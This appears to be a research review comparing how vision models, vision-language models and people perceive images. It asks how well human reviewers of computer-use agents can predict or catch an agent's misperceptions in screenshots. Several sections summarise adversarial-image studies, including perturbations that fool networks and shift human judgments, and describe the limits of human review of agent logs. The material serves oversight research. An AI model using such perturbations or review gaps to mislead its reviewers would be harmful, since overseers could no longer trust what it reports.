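On every test, the network closest to people was an intermediate mixture. The best value ranged from about 0.3, for relying on the same parts of an image as people do, to about 0.8, for being uncertain about the same images, so no single setting makes a network human-like in general. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best mixed networks chose the shape almost 70 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent for people. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that similarity to people doesn't guarantee safety or robustness.

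Some apparent effects of generative training have a simpler cause. Imagen, Google's image generator, stood out for making the same mistakes as people when used as a classifier. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) traces this to the way Imagen shrinks its input, which removes fine detail. Most of the ordinary classifiers tested matched people's mistakes even more closely when their input was blurred, without any retraining. This may be because people also pick up little fine detail when they see an image only briefly, as in these experiments.

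This is a gain on the benchmark, but it could make an agent worse. A reviewer can look at a screenshot for as long as necessary and zoom in on the small print. An agent whose input has been blurred to match a brief human glimpse would be unable to read it.

Similarity to people can also rise on one measure while it falls on another. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP model through training. Its agreement with people's ratings of image distortions peaked early and then declined, while the model became less sensitive to noise and relied less on texture. The layer that best matches people may not be the final one. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched people best at their final layer, but transformers trained on images with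 text matched them best in their middle layers. A high score for the best layer therefore doesn't show that the model's answer resembles a person's.

### The case for convergence

Despite these difficulties, models and people may perceive in related ways. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Kamao and colleagues discuss, networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If people have learned much the same regularities from the same world, better models should come to resemble people without special training.

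*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for this. Fukiage tested 25 image and video generators, which learn to restore images after noise has been added. Their prediction error on this task, or loss, roughly measures how improbable an image is. Fukiage compared how much altering an image raised the loss with how much less natural people found the altered version.

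One set of images used the Thatcher effect, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. The generators showed the same pattern, as their loss rose much more for upright faces. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.84 for the best model and 0.75 for the median one. For a second set, computer-generated scenes with faulty shadows, reflections or lighting, the best correlation was 0.64 and the median 0.33. People and models were both sensitive to some physical errors but not others. The best generators matched people more closely than the best image encoders, even though Fukiage chose the most favourable layer of each encoder.

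Like Feather's correlation of 0.73, the figure for faces should be read with caution because it combines two groups. Upright faces produce large effects in both models and people, and inverted faces produce small ones. After Fukiage removed the average difference between the groups, the best correlation on faces fell to 0.53 and the median to 0.41. There is still a real relationship for faces, and the best correlation for scenes barely changed, at 0.62.

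The generators also clearly failed to match people's judgments in some cases. People objected strongly to reflections of slightly the wrong colour, but the generators' losses changed only a little. Faulty reflections changed the losses of larger models more, but those losses did not agree better with people's judgments. This counts against the idea that scale alone will remove every mismatch.

Kamao's team found similarly uneven results in an adversarially trained network. People were more sensitive to changes in its late features than in its early ones, which the team interprets as a sign that the late features match human perception better. The comparison used only texture statistics, but it suggests that training a network to resist small changes can leave its early processing quite unlike ours.

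### Which gains help a reviewer

If adversarial training makes a model reliably ignore changes up to a given size, a reviewer has less reason to worry that an invisible change within that limit caused an answer. The developer first has to check that the limit doesn't also cover changes that matter, by asking people to label altered inputs. For an agent that handles payments, those inputs should include altered digits.

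More recognizable metamers give more support to the opposite inference, that whatever a model treats as the same will also look the same to a person. But none of the networks came close enough for a reviewer to rely on that inference. Better accuracy on difficult natural photographs means fewer surprising mistakes, but a reviewer can't use it to determine what the model perceived in any particular image.

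Agreement with people about odd ones out, shared mistakes on blurred images and correlations with ratings of naturalness are mainly improvements on benchmarks. Fukiage found that a generator's loss for a single image had little relation to how natural people thought the image looked, so that loss alone may not help an oversight system flag suspicious images. Subtracting the loss for the unaltered original gave a useful signal, but a reviewer who has the original can compare the two files directly.

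## How well can people tell what a model saw?

A mismatch that training can't remove would do less harm if people could predict it. A reviewer who knew that an agent misreads pale grey print, for example, would check the pale grey print. Experiments on how well people anticipate a model's answers seem to disagree, partly because they measure three different abilities:

- choosing the model's answer from a short list
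- noticing, without a prompt, that the model will get something wrong
- being swayed by the same input, so that whatever misleads the model also shifts the person's judgment

Suppose an agent misreads 1,250 on a blurred invoice as 1,280. Someone who is told about the mistake and guesses that the agent read 1,280 rather than 7,250 is choosing from a list. Someone who sees the blurred figure beforehand and suspects that the agent will misread it is noticing. Someone who also reads the figure as 1,280 is swayed. A reviewer with several hundred screenshots needs to notice likely misreadings, because choosing from a list or being swayed doesn't help them decide which screenshots to check.

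### Choosing the answer from a list

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers about pictures. In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess the machine's answer. Each experiment had 200 online participants, except the last, which had 400. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a classifier confidently labels as an object, such as a golden blob labeled "bagel". In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these patterns, each with the classifier's label and one random label. They picked the classifier's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

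For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average:

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
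| Patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static | 8 images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
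| Photographs with a small noisy patch | 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two percentages differ so much because Zhou and Firestone counted how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the machine about once, so a participant with two matches counted as above chance despite 46 misses. They also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures.

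The scores also suggest that participants relied on elimination. If they had recognized some of the patterns and guessed blindly at the rest, the score of 74 percent with two labels would mean they recognized 48 percent of them, while the score of 10 percent with 48 labels would mean they recognized only 8 percent of the same patterns. Recognition shouldn't depend so heavily on the number of labels, but elimination gets harder as labels are added. When the only options are "bagel" and "pinwheel," a participant can choose "bagel" for a golden blob because it looks more like a bagel.

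Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection, so they ran the experiment with the machine's first and second choices. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the machine's second choice isn't necessarily the most tempting alternative for a person. They showed 200 people ten of the patterns, with four possible labels for each. For a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the classifier called a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which could contain such a curve. People agreed with the classifier 28.5 percent of the time, when chance would give 25 percent, compared with 49.8 percent when the alternatives were chosen at random.

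The choice of pictures mattered just as much. When Dujmović and colleagues used the patterns that people had rated least like their labels, people's agreement with the classifier fell below chance, although the classifier's confidence was as high as before. They also generated new images that looked like static, and people did not reliably match any of them to the classifier's labels.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants would have identified many of the machine's labels without seeing the options, or that anyone could see the gibbon in the well-known altered photograph of a panda. Their experiments do show that some machine errors make sense to people afterwards. That can help a reviewer who already knows that something went wrong and wants to know whether the agent could have misread a particular digit.

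Forced choice can also reveal things that people perceive but wouldn't mention. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), which tested people on speech commands designed for machines, concludes that people experience more than they freely report. But a reviewer who opens a log gets no list of possible errors to choose from, so they may never report what they noticed.

### Being swayed by the same image

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested whether images that fool several models also mislead people. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some of the photographs to make ten networks give the wrong answer, changing each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255. For comparison,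 they flipped the same alterations upside down and added them to other copies of the photographs. The flipped alterations were just as large but almost never fooled the networks used for testing.

People made more mistakes when the alterations were the right way up than when they were upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in this experiment. When Elsayed's team altered a photograph of something other than a cat or dog, such as an aeroplane, to make networks answer "dog", people who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" chose "dog" more often than chance, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see. People with unlimited time generally still recognized what the altered photographs showed.

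Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes smaller. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose, for example, which version of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. The team had altered one version to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. The alterations shifted each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

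With a change of 2 levels, people chose the version that the alteration favoured 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A network that the team hadn't used to make the images did so 85.3 percent of the time. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, similarly gives the bias at this size as 2 to 3 percent. The bias grew with the size of the change. It averaged 5 to 7 percentage points over all four sizes, so the three larger ones must have averaged roughly 6 to 9. Two similar experiments gave overall averages of 3 to 5 and 5 to 7 points.

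A reviewer wouldn't get any warning from this small bias. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, even though they leaned slightly towards the networks' answer. When participants had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

Changes designed with an adversarially trained network have a much larger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. They limited the ℓ₂ norm of the changes to 30, with colour values running from 0 to 1. After correction for careless slips, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph. When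 the researchers designed the changes to suggest a particular animal, people reported that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size designed with a standard network disrupted people's answers only slightly and did not steer them toward the chosen animal.

The brief viewing time doesn't explain the result, because viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. But the changes are clearly visible. A change with a norm of 30, spread evenly over the image, would shift every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, and the network can instead concentrate it where it has the most effect. People still needed changes about twice as large as the networks did to be disrupted equally often.

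The result is good evidence that adversarial training brings a model's sensitivities closer to a person's, but that doesn't mean people become better at catching the model's errors. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a bird to both the agent and the reviewer, the reviewer has no reason to question the answer "bird".

### Expecting the model to be right

Tests of whether people can predict a model's errors come closer to a reviewer's task. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs with two possible labels and asked which one the classifier ResNet-50 had chosen. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs, but participants received no feedback. The 76 people given no explanations predicted 85 percent of its correct answers but only 33 percent of its errors.

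People predicted fewer than half of the classifier's errors, which is worse than a coin toss, because they tended to assume that it would answer as they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. It was strongest for familiar categories, where people found the right answer easy. That is worrying for oversight, because printed words and numbers are among the most familiar things to a reviewer.

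Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found the same tendency in a second experiment by an overlapping team. They tested 160 people, in four groups of 40, on 89 images. Some were natural adversarial images, unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently get wrong although people find them easy. One group received no help. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. A third saw four example pictures, two for each possible answer, and the last group got both kinds of help. The coefficients in the team's statistical model correspond to these success rates for a typical participant and category:

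| Help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong, ordinary photograph | Classifier wrong, natural adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Saliency maps nearly doubled the share of errors that people predicted on natural adversarial images, but only raised it to chance level. The paper describes the maps' benefit as about four times that of the examples, but its coefficients, 1.01 for the maps and 0.46 for the examples, suggest it was about twice as large.

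Both kinds of help also made people doubt more of the correct answers, which matters a lot when errors are rare. If a classifier got 50 of 1,000 ordinary photographs wrong, a person without help would, at these rates, catch 14 errors and wrongly doubt 26 correct answers. With saliency maps they would catch 22 and doubt about 50, and with examples they would catch 16 and doubt 110. A real reviewer would probably do worse, because one of the two options shown to participants was the classifier's actual answer.

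Other studies of saliency maps have had mixed results. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes some studies in which the maps either made no difference or did harm when the AI was correct. It also found that the maps didn't help people anticipate errors when the AI had picked out a different object in the picture. With language models, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people did better with no explanation than with machine-made highlighting of the text.

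Practice doesn't help much either, at least over a short session. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as baseball-related, in three rounds of 20. They learned the classifier's answer after every picture and could earn a bonus for doing well. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in each round, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would score 14. People who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0 in the first round, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third.

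In the last two rounds, other participants also saw the four pictures that the classifier's features placed closest to the one in question. They averaged 13.9 and then 14.3, barely better than if they had always trusted the classifier. Their own accuracy at saying whether a picture showed baseball fell from 98.9 percent in the first round to 92.4 percent in the second. Seeing pictures grouped the way the classifier groups them seems to have made people slightly worse at recognizing baseball themselves. That is a serious problem for reviewers, because they check the agent against their own reading of the input.

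The most encouraging evidence comes from *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023). In its five experiments, which also used natural adversarial images, people could predict better than chance which photographs machines would get wrong, and how. This may be compatible with the other results. People can sense that a photograph is unusual, which helps them look for likely failures, but when they have to predict one answer at a time, they may fall back on what they see themselves. If so, asking reviewers "Which of these might the agent have misread?" should work better than asking them to approve each step. However, all of these experiments told people to think about the machine's answers, so none measured what people notice without a prompt.

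### Do these results apply to current models?

The classifiers in these experiments chose from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model can give any answer, so its exact mistakes are harder to guess. Recent studies comparing people with such models mostly measure whether they make the same mistakes, rather than whether people can predict the mistakes a model will make.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. On the same 60 questions, two people averaged 67 percent, while GLM-5V-Turbo scored 28 percent, Qwen3.7-Plus 30 percent and GPT-5.5 18 percent. A reviewer who assumed that any of these models saw what the reviewer saw would have been wrong on more than a third of the questions. Reviewers also can't assume that models always see less than people do, because on one type of question in the full test, the best model scored 88 percent and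 people averaged 71 percent. On another type, the model scored 18 percent and people 89 percent.

Current models also share some human errors. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), five models misjudged which dot a line was heading for, in the same direction as people. A reviewer who checked such an answer by eye would probably approve it. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models' and people's errors on a broader range of questions about images. Models that encode the image and the question separately tended to share errors with people who had only glimpsed the image, while the errors of models that process the two together, as most current vision-language models do, were more like those of people who had longer to look.

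Sharing a reviewer's errors makes a model less strange to the reviewer but can also make the reviewer less useful as a check. If a model and a reviewer each misread 10 percent of inputs independently, both will misread about 1 percent. If they misread exactly the same inputs, both will misread 10 percent, and the reviewer will catch none of the model's errors.

The input often contains signs that a model will fail. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small trained program that predicts from an image and a question whether a larger model will answer wrongly. The program's AUC was 0.79 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the errors aren't random, though people may not be able to see the signs that the program learned.

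To test whether reviewers can tell which screenshots an agent misread, a developer could give them real screenshots, including some the agent had misread, without saying how many. The reviewers would mark the ones they thought the agent had misread, and the developer would count both the errors they caught and their false alarms. Overall accuracy would be the wrong measure, because if the agent reads 98 of 100 screenshots correctly, a reviewer who never doubts it will be 98 percent accurate without catching any errors.

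## How often do current models misperceive ordinary inputs?

A developer preparing such a test would like to know roughly how many misread screenshots to expect. Most of the experiments described so far can't provide that estimate, because researchers designed the images to expose a weakness. Benchmarks with everyday pictures and questions give a better estimate, but their results still depend on the choice of questions, and models sometimes answer without using the image.

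### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of which come with an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, so the team could measure consistency as well as accuracy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100 percent when one correct answer in four attempts was enough. They averaged 85.8 percent on the strictest measure, where a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts.

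Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports scores for individual models. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8 percent on a single try and passing 92.4 percent of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 percent. The models couldn't run code or search the web, so an agent that can crop and enlarge an image might do better.

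The two Astra scores show that its errors are concentrated in a few families. If each answer had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, Astra would pass only 70 percent of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed far more. This is fairly good news for a reviewer, because an error that recurs on one type of question is easier to learn about than one that could turn up anywhere.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

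If a model gets 3 percent of all answers wrong and the 73 percent figure applies to its errors, misperception causes wrong answers to roughly 2.2 percent of all questions. Only 316 of the 544 questions have an image, so the rate among those is about 3.8 percent.

### How the choice of questions affects the rates

That 3.8 percent isn't an estimate for an agent's ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues selected the questions partly for being difficult for models. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

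This filter strongly favours questions that models often get wrong. If all five models had a 1 percent chance of error on a question, the question would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent, chance of passing the filter. If they had a 10 percent chance of error, it would have an 88 percent chance of passing. The filter excludes questions that the models always answer correctly, and most of what an agent reads in a day may be of that kind. The exam's error rates are therefore probably higher than the rates for easy questions in general.

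Other parts of the selection lower the measured error rate. The team required questions that people find easy, which excludes blurred scans, tiny print and other inputs that both people and models struggle with and that agents often encounter. The five models used for filtering were also older than the top-scoring models. Astra improved on questions that the previous generation got wrong, but it would score lower on a new set chosen for its own failures.

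The team also looked for failures with "shock value", meaning that a wrong answer from a leading model would seem absurd. Because nearly every error on the exam is surprising by design, we can't use the exam to estimate what share of a model's errors would surprise people, just as we can't use newspaper stories about plane crashes to estimate how often planes crash.

Even these questions don't show that people see better than the best models overall. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, yet the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, 7 points below Astra. But comparing averages doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. Some of the raters' mistakes were probably slips of attention that people would correct on a second look, while a model may repeat a miscount however many times it looks.

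### Strong on objects, weak on lines

The mistakes with position and counting fit a pattern that researchers had found in older models. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), a University of Auckland team ran 51 vision tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Clinicians use 29 of these tests to examine patients, for example after a stroke, and the other 22 come from experimental psychology. The testing took place between August and November 2024, so the scores are out of date.

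The models could name a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette. They did badly at comparing the lengths of two lines, deciding which of two unfamiliar blobs matched a third, and telling overlapping shapes apart. On average, they did slightly better than people on tests of object recognition and much worse on tests of simple features and of how parts form a whole.

The team counted a deficit as clinically significant if a model scored more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had 18 such deficits in 50 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 16. If scores followed a bell curve, a typical healthy adult would have about one.

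These counts depend on how much human scores vary, so they aren't error rates. On a test where nearly everyone scores 98 or 99 percent, the standard deviation is so small that a model scoring 93 percent has a "significant" deficit. On a harder test with widely varying human scores, a model could make many more mistakes without having a significant deficit. Average accuracy across all tests and models was about 70 percent, but that figure mixes tests with different numbers of options.

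The models' pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more informative for a reviewer than the counts. Storrs, the study's senior author, explains in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* that this combination is extremely rare in people. When people have trouble with only some visual functions, they usually struggle with complex things such as faces. So a reviewer who watches an agent correctly name every object in a cluttered photograph will naturally assume, as they safely could about a colleague, that it can also tell which of two bars in a chart is longer, but that assumption wasn't safe for these models.

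As with CLIP, the training captions may be partly responsible. Storrs points out that few of them give a line's exact position or length. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, propose a related cause that scaling up models wouldn't remove. They argue that pictures and words contain different information, so a model can't translate neatly between its visual and verbal encodings.

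In one example, two photographs of small birds on branches have nearly interchangeable captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but their image encodings have a similarity of −0.06. Two city scenes have nearly identical image encodings (0.96) but rather different captions (0.44). Image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2 percent of the pairs in a standard captioned collection.

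Gideoni and colleagues also prove a condition for translation by a linear map, the simple kind of connection that many vision-language models use. Any relationship that holds among the encodings on one side, such as zebra = horse + stripes, must also hold on the other. They tested 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75 percent of the time, and image models less than 45 percent. The test is hard for image models because a photograph can't easily show what makes a city a capital. This difficulty is part of Gideoni and colleagues' argument, because no amount of training on photographs will supply information that photographs lack.

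Models whose image and language parts were better matched had fewer of the known simple failures. This is a correlation, and the failures of a large commercial model may have other causes. The argument is also about whether such failures will disappear rather than how common they are. A model that gets 98 percent of easy questions right may still have this flaw but fail because of it less often.

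Current models still do poorly on some harder visual tests. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos, Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 53.6 percent, each give or take about 4 points. Some errors will come from bad reasoning about things the model saw correctly, so the error rates of about 45 percent don't measure how often these models misperceive the inputs.

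### Accuracy and human-like mistakes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) measured whether models and people go wrong on the same inputs, which an error rate doesn't show. It covered 45 models: 15 vision encoders, seven open vision-language models and 23 commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but there were no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

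Athreya and Malladi used tasks related to Gestalt grouping, the way human vision organizes separate parts into wholes. In the task most useful for comparing errors, the observer sorts 80 solid black silhouettes into 16 categories. Ten people had done this task in earlier research, so Athreya and Malladi knew which silhouettes people found difficult.

The obvious approach is to count how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, but two accurate observers will agree most of the time anyway. If an agent and its reviewer each read 90 of 100 inputs correctly and their errors are unrelated, one would expect them to be both right on 81 and both wrong on 1, an agreement of 82 percent. Error consistency, written κ, measures agreement beyond that level:

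κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the reviewer also misreads six of the ten inputs that the agent misreads, both are wrong on 6 and both are right on 86. Observed agreement is then 92 percent, and κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.56. κ would be 1 if they misread the same ten inputs, and −0.11 if they never misread the same input.

Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.49 on the silhouettes. Thirty-four of the 45 models exceeded the human accuracy of 71.9 percent, but only four of those matched people's mistakes as closely as people matched each other's. The table shows those four, followed by some other recent models, with their scores on a second task, counting the colours in a scatterplot.

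| Observer | Silhouettes named correctly | Error consistency with people (κ) | Colours counted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 (average pair) | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.48 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 | 45.0% |
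| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 | 70.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 identified about three more of the 80 silhouettes correctly than Opus 4.6 did, while κ fell from 0.59 to 0.33. These values are uncertain because the sample is small, but they illustrate how a team upgrading an agent might see a slightly better benchmark score and miss that its reviewers' experience of where the old version went wrong may no longer apply.

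Human-like errors on one task also don't imply good or human-like performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ in the study but counted the colours correctly in only 11 of 40 scatterplots. This is a fairly ordinary task for an agent, and none of the commercial models got more than three-quarters right. The newer models in *Humanity's First Exam* may do better.

Two further tasks asked for the odd one out among three colours or three objects. These questions have no independent correct answer, so people's usual choice served as one. GPT-5.5 came closest to people's choices on the objects, matching them 56 percent of the time. The practical limit is about 86 percent, because people aren't fully consistent themselves. A model that groups things differently from people hasn't made an error in the usual sense, but if a reviewer asks an agent to "archive the similar ones", it may archive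 different files from the ones the reviewer meant.

κ depends only on whether each answer is right, so a person who mistakes a bear for a dog and a model that mistakes it for a truck count as consistent. κ also varied widely between people, from 0.15 to 0.81 for individual pairs, so an agent's errors may closely match one reviewer's and hardly match another's.

### Finding the right place to click

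A computer-use agent has to do more than recognize what is on the screen. It has to turn "the Save icon" into coordinates, and a grounding error occurs when it picks the wrong position and acts on the wrong object. Benchmarks such as ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, test this step in isolation. Each item has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct target. The model gives a point (*x*, *y*), which counts as correct if it falls inside the box:

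left ≤ *x* ≤ right and top ≤ *y* ≤ bottom

Grounding accuracy is the share of items on which the model's chosen point falls inside the target, so it depends heavily on the target's size. If a model receives a 1,456-pixel-wide copy of a screen 3,840 pixels wide, a 24-pixel-wide icon shrinks to about 9 pixels, and a point 5 pixels to the side of its centre misses it. A point equally far from the centre of a button 100 pixels wide in the copy would still be inside it. Two models' scores are comparable only if both received images of the same size and had the same opportunity to zoom in.

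A miss by one pixel lowers the score as much as a click on the far side of the screen. A click on an empty margin, where nothing happens, also lowers it as much as a click on the Delete icon next to Save. The difference between those last two errors may matter most for oversight, and a developer can recover it by recording which object each wrong click would have hit.

OSWorld measures whether an agent completes a task, which depends on more than perception. It gives the agent a task on a virtual computer, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet, and a program checks the state of the machine at the end. An agent that sees everything correctly can fail because it planned badly. It can also misclick several times and still pass, if it notices that the wrong menu has opened and closes it.

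Rojas points out that small error rates compound when a task has many steps. If 99 percent of an agent's clicks hit their target and any miss ruins the task, it will complete a 20-click task 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten misses, it will complete the task 98 percent of the time. The grounding error rate is the same in both cases, so one can't infer it from the success rate. A high score on a benchmark like OSWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent rarely misperceives the screen, even though it is good evidence that the agent gets its work done.

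A grounding score also doesn't cover everything that an agent has to see. An agent might click in the right field but type an amount it has misread. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are closer to testing for that kind of mistake, but Kelly and colleagues left out agents and their tools so that the results would reflect the model alone. To find how often a particular agent misperceives its inputs, its developer would have to take a random sample of its real screenshots, have people write down the relevant facts, and compare these with what the agent reports.

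### Why fewer errors can be harder to review

Once a developer has such a sample, it can provide three different measures. Say the agent misreads 20 of 1,000 screenshots:

- The error rate is 2 percent.
- The overlap with human errors depends on how many of those 20 people also misread. If they misread five, the overlap is 25 percent. (κ also takes into account the overlap expected by chance.)
- The share of surprising errors depends on how many of the 20 a person would not have suspected beforehand. If reviewers would have picked out eight as risky, the other 12 were surprising, or 60 percent.

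An error can be unsurprising even when overlap is low. For example, a reviewer who reads pale grey print easily may know from experience that the agent can't. Researchers routinely measure the error rate, and Athreya and Malladi show how to measure overlap when human answers exist. Measuring the share of surprising errors requires a prediction test like the one described earlier, and the closest results so far come from the experiments with older image classifiers.

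The share of surprising errors can matter more to a reviewer than the error rate. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 screenshots, and a reviewer has time to check 100 from each and recognizes every error in those. Agent A makes 50 errors, 45 of them on the 100 screenshots with small grey print. The reviewer checks those 100, catches 45 errors and misses 5. Agent B makes 20 errors, but they are scattered unpredictably, so the reviewer will catch about 2 and miss about 18, whichever 100 they check. To miss only 5 of agent B's errors, they would have to check about 750 screenshots.

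B is the better agent without review. It would also be better with review if it made fewer than about 6 errors in 1,000, because the same 100 checks would then leave fewer than the 5 errors that remain with agent A. Severity also matters, since 18 slightly misplaced clicks may do less harm than 5 wrong payments.

Agent A's advantage also disappears if the reviewer has trouble reading the same grey print. A reviewer who misreads it in the same way on 30 of the 45 screenshots will catch only 15 errors and miss 35, almost twice as many as with agent B. Errors are therefore easiest to catch when reviewers can predict them but don't make them themselves.

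## Do people who review agents' work notice errors of perception?

Studies of people overseeing agents suggest that reviewers miss many errors, whereas the comparison of agents A and B assumed that they recognize every error in the screenshots they check. In the two studies that measured this most directly, participants missed between a third and three-fifths of the errors. Those rates may not apply to misperceptions, because few of the errors involved perception and a misperception leaves unusual traces in a log.

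### How a misreading looks in a log

If an agent misreads the 1,250 euros on the invoice as 1,280, its log will contain entries like these:

1. A screenshot of the invoice. It looks normal, and the reviewer reads the correct figure, 1,250.
2. The agent's reasoning, which gives the amount due as 1,280 euros and the next step as entering it. This makes sense given what the agent believed.
3. A click at (728, 410), then the typed text "1280". The click is only a pair of coordinates.
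4. A screenshot of the payment form, with 1,280 in the right field and no error message.
5. A summary reporting that the agent paid the invoice.

The only contradiction is between the digits in the first screenshot and the agent's reasoning, so the reviewer has to compare the two to catch the error. During a long run, the agent may state hundreds of facts, any of which could be the misread one. People also tend to assume that an AI sees what they see, so a reviewer who has just read 1,250 has little reason to make the comparison.

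A wrong click is also hard to spot, because the agent may refer to the Save icon in its reasoning while the log records the click as coordinates, and the reviewer has to work out what was there. *CUADebug* (2026) describes a tool that marks each click on the screenshot and lists the screen's elements as text. Six trained researchers used it to trace failures, partly by looking for mismatches between what the agent intended and what happened on the screen. They had an advantage over most reviewers because they knew that every run they examined had failed.

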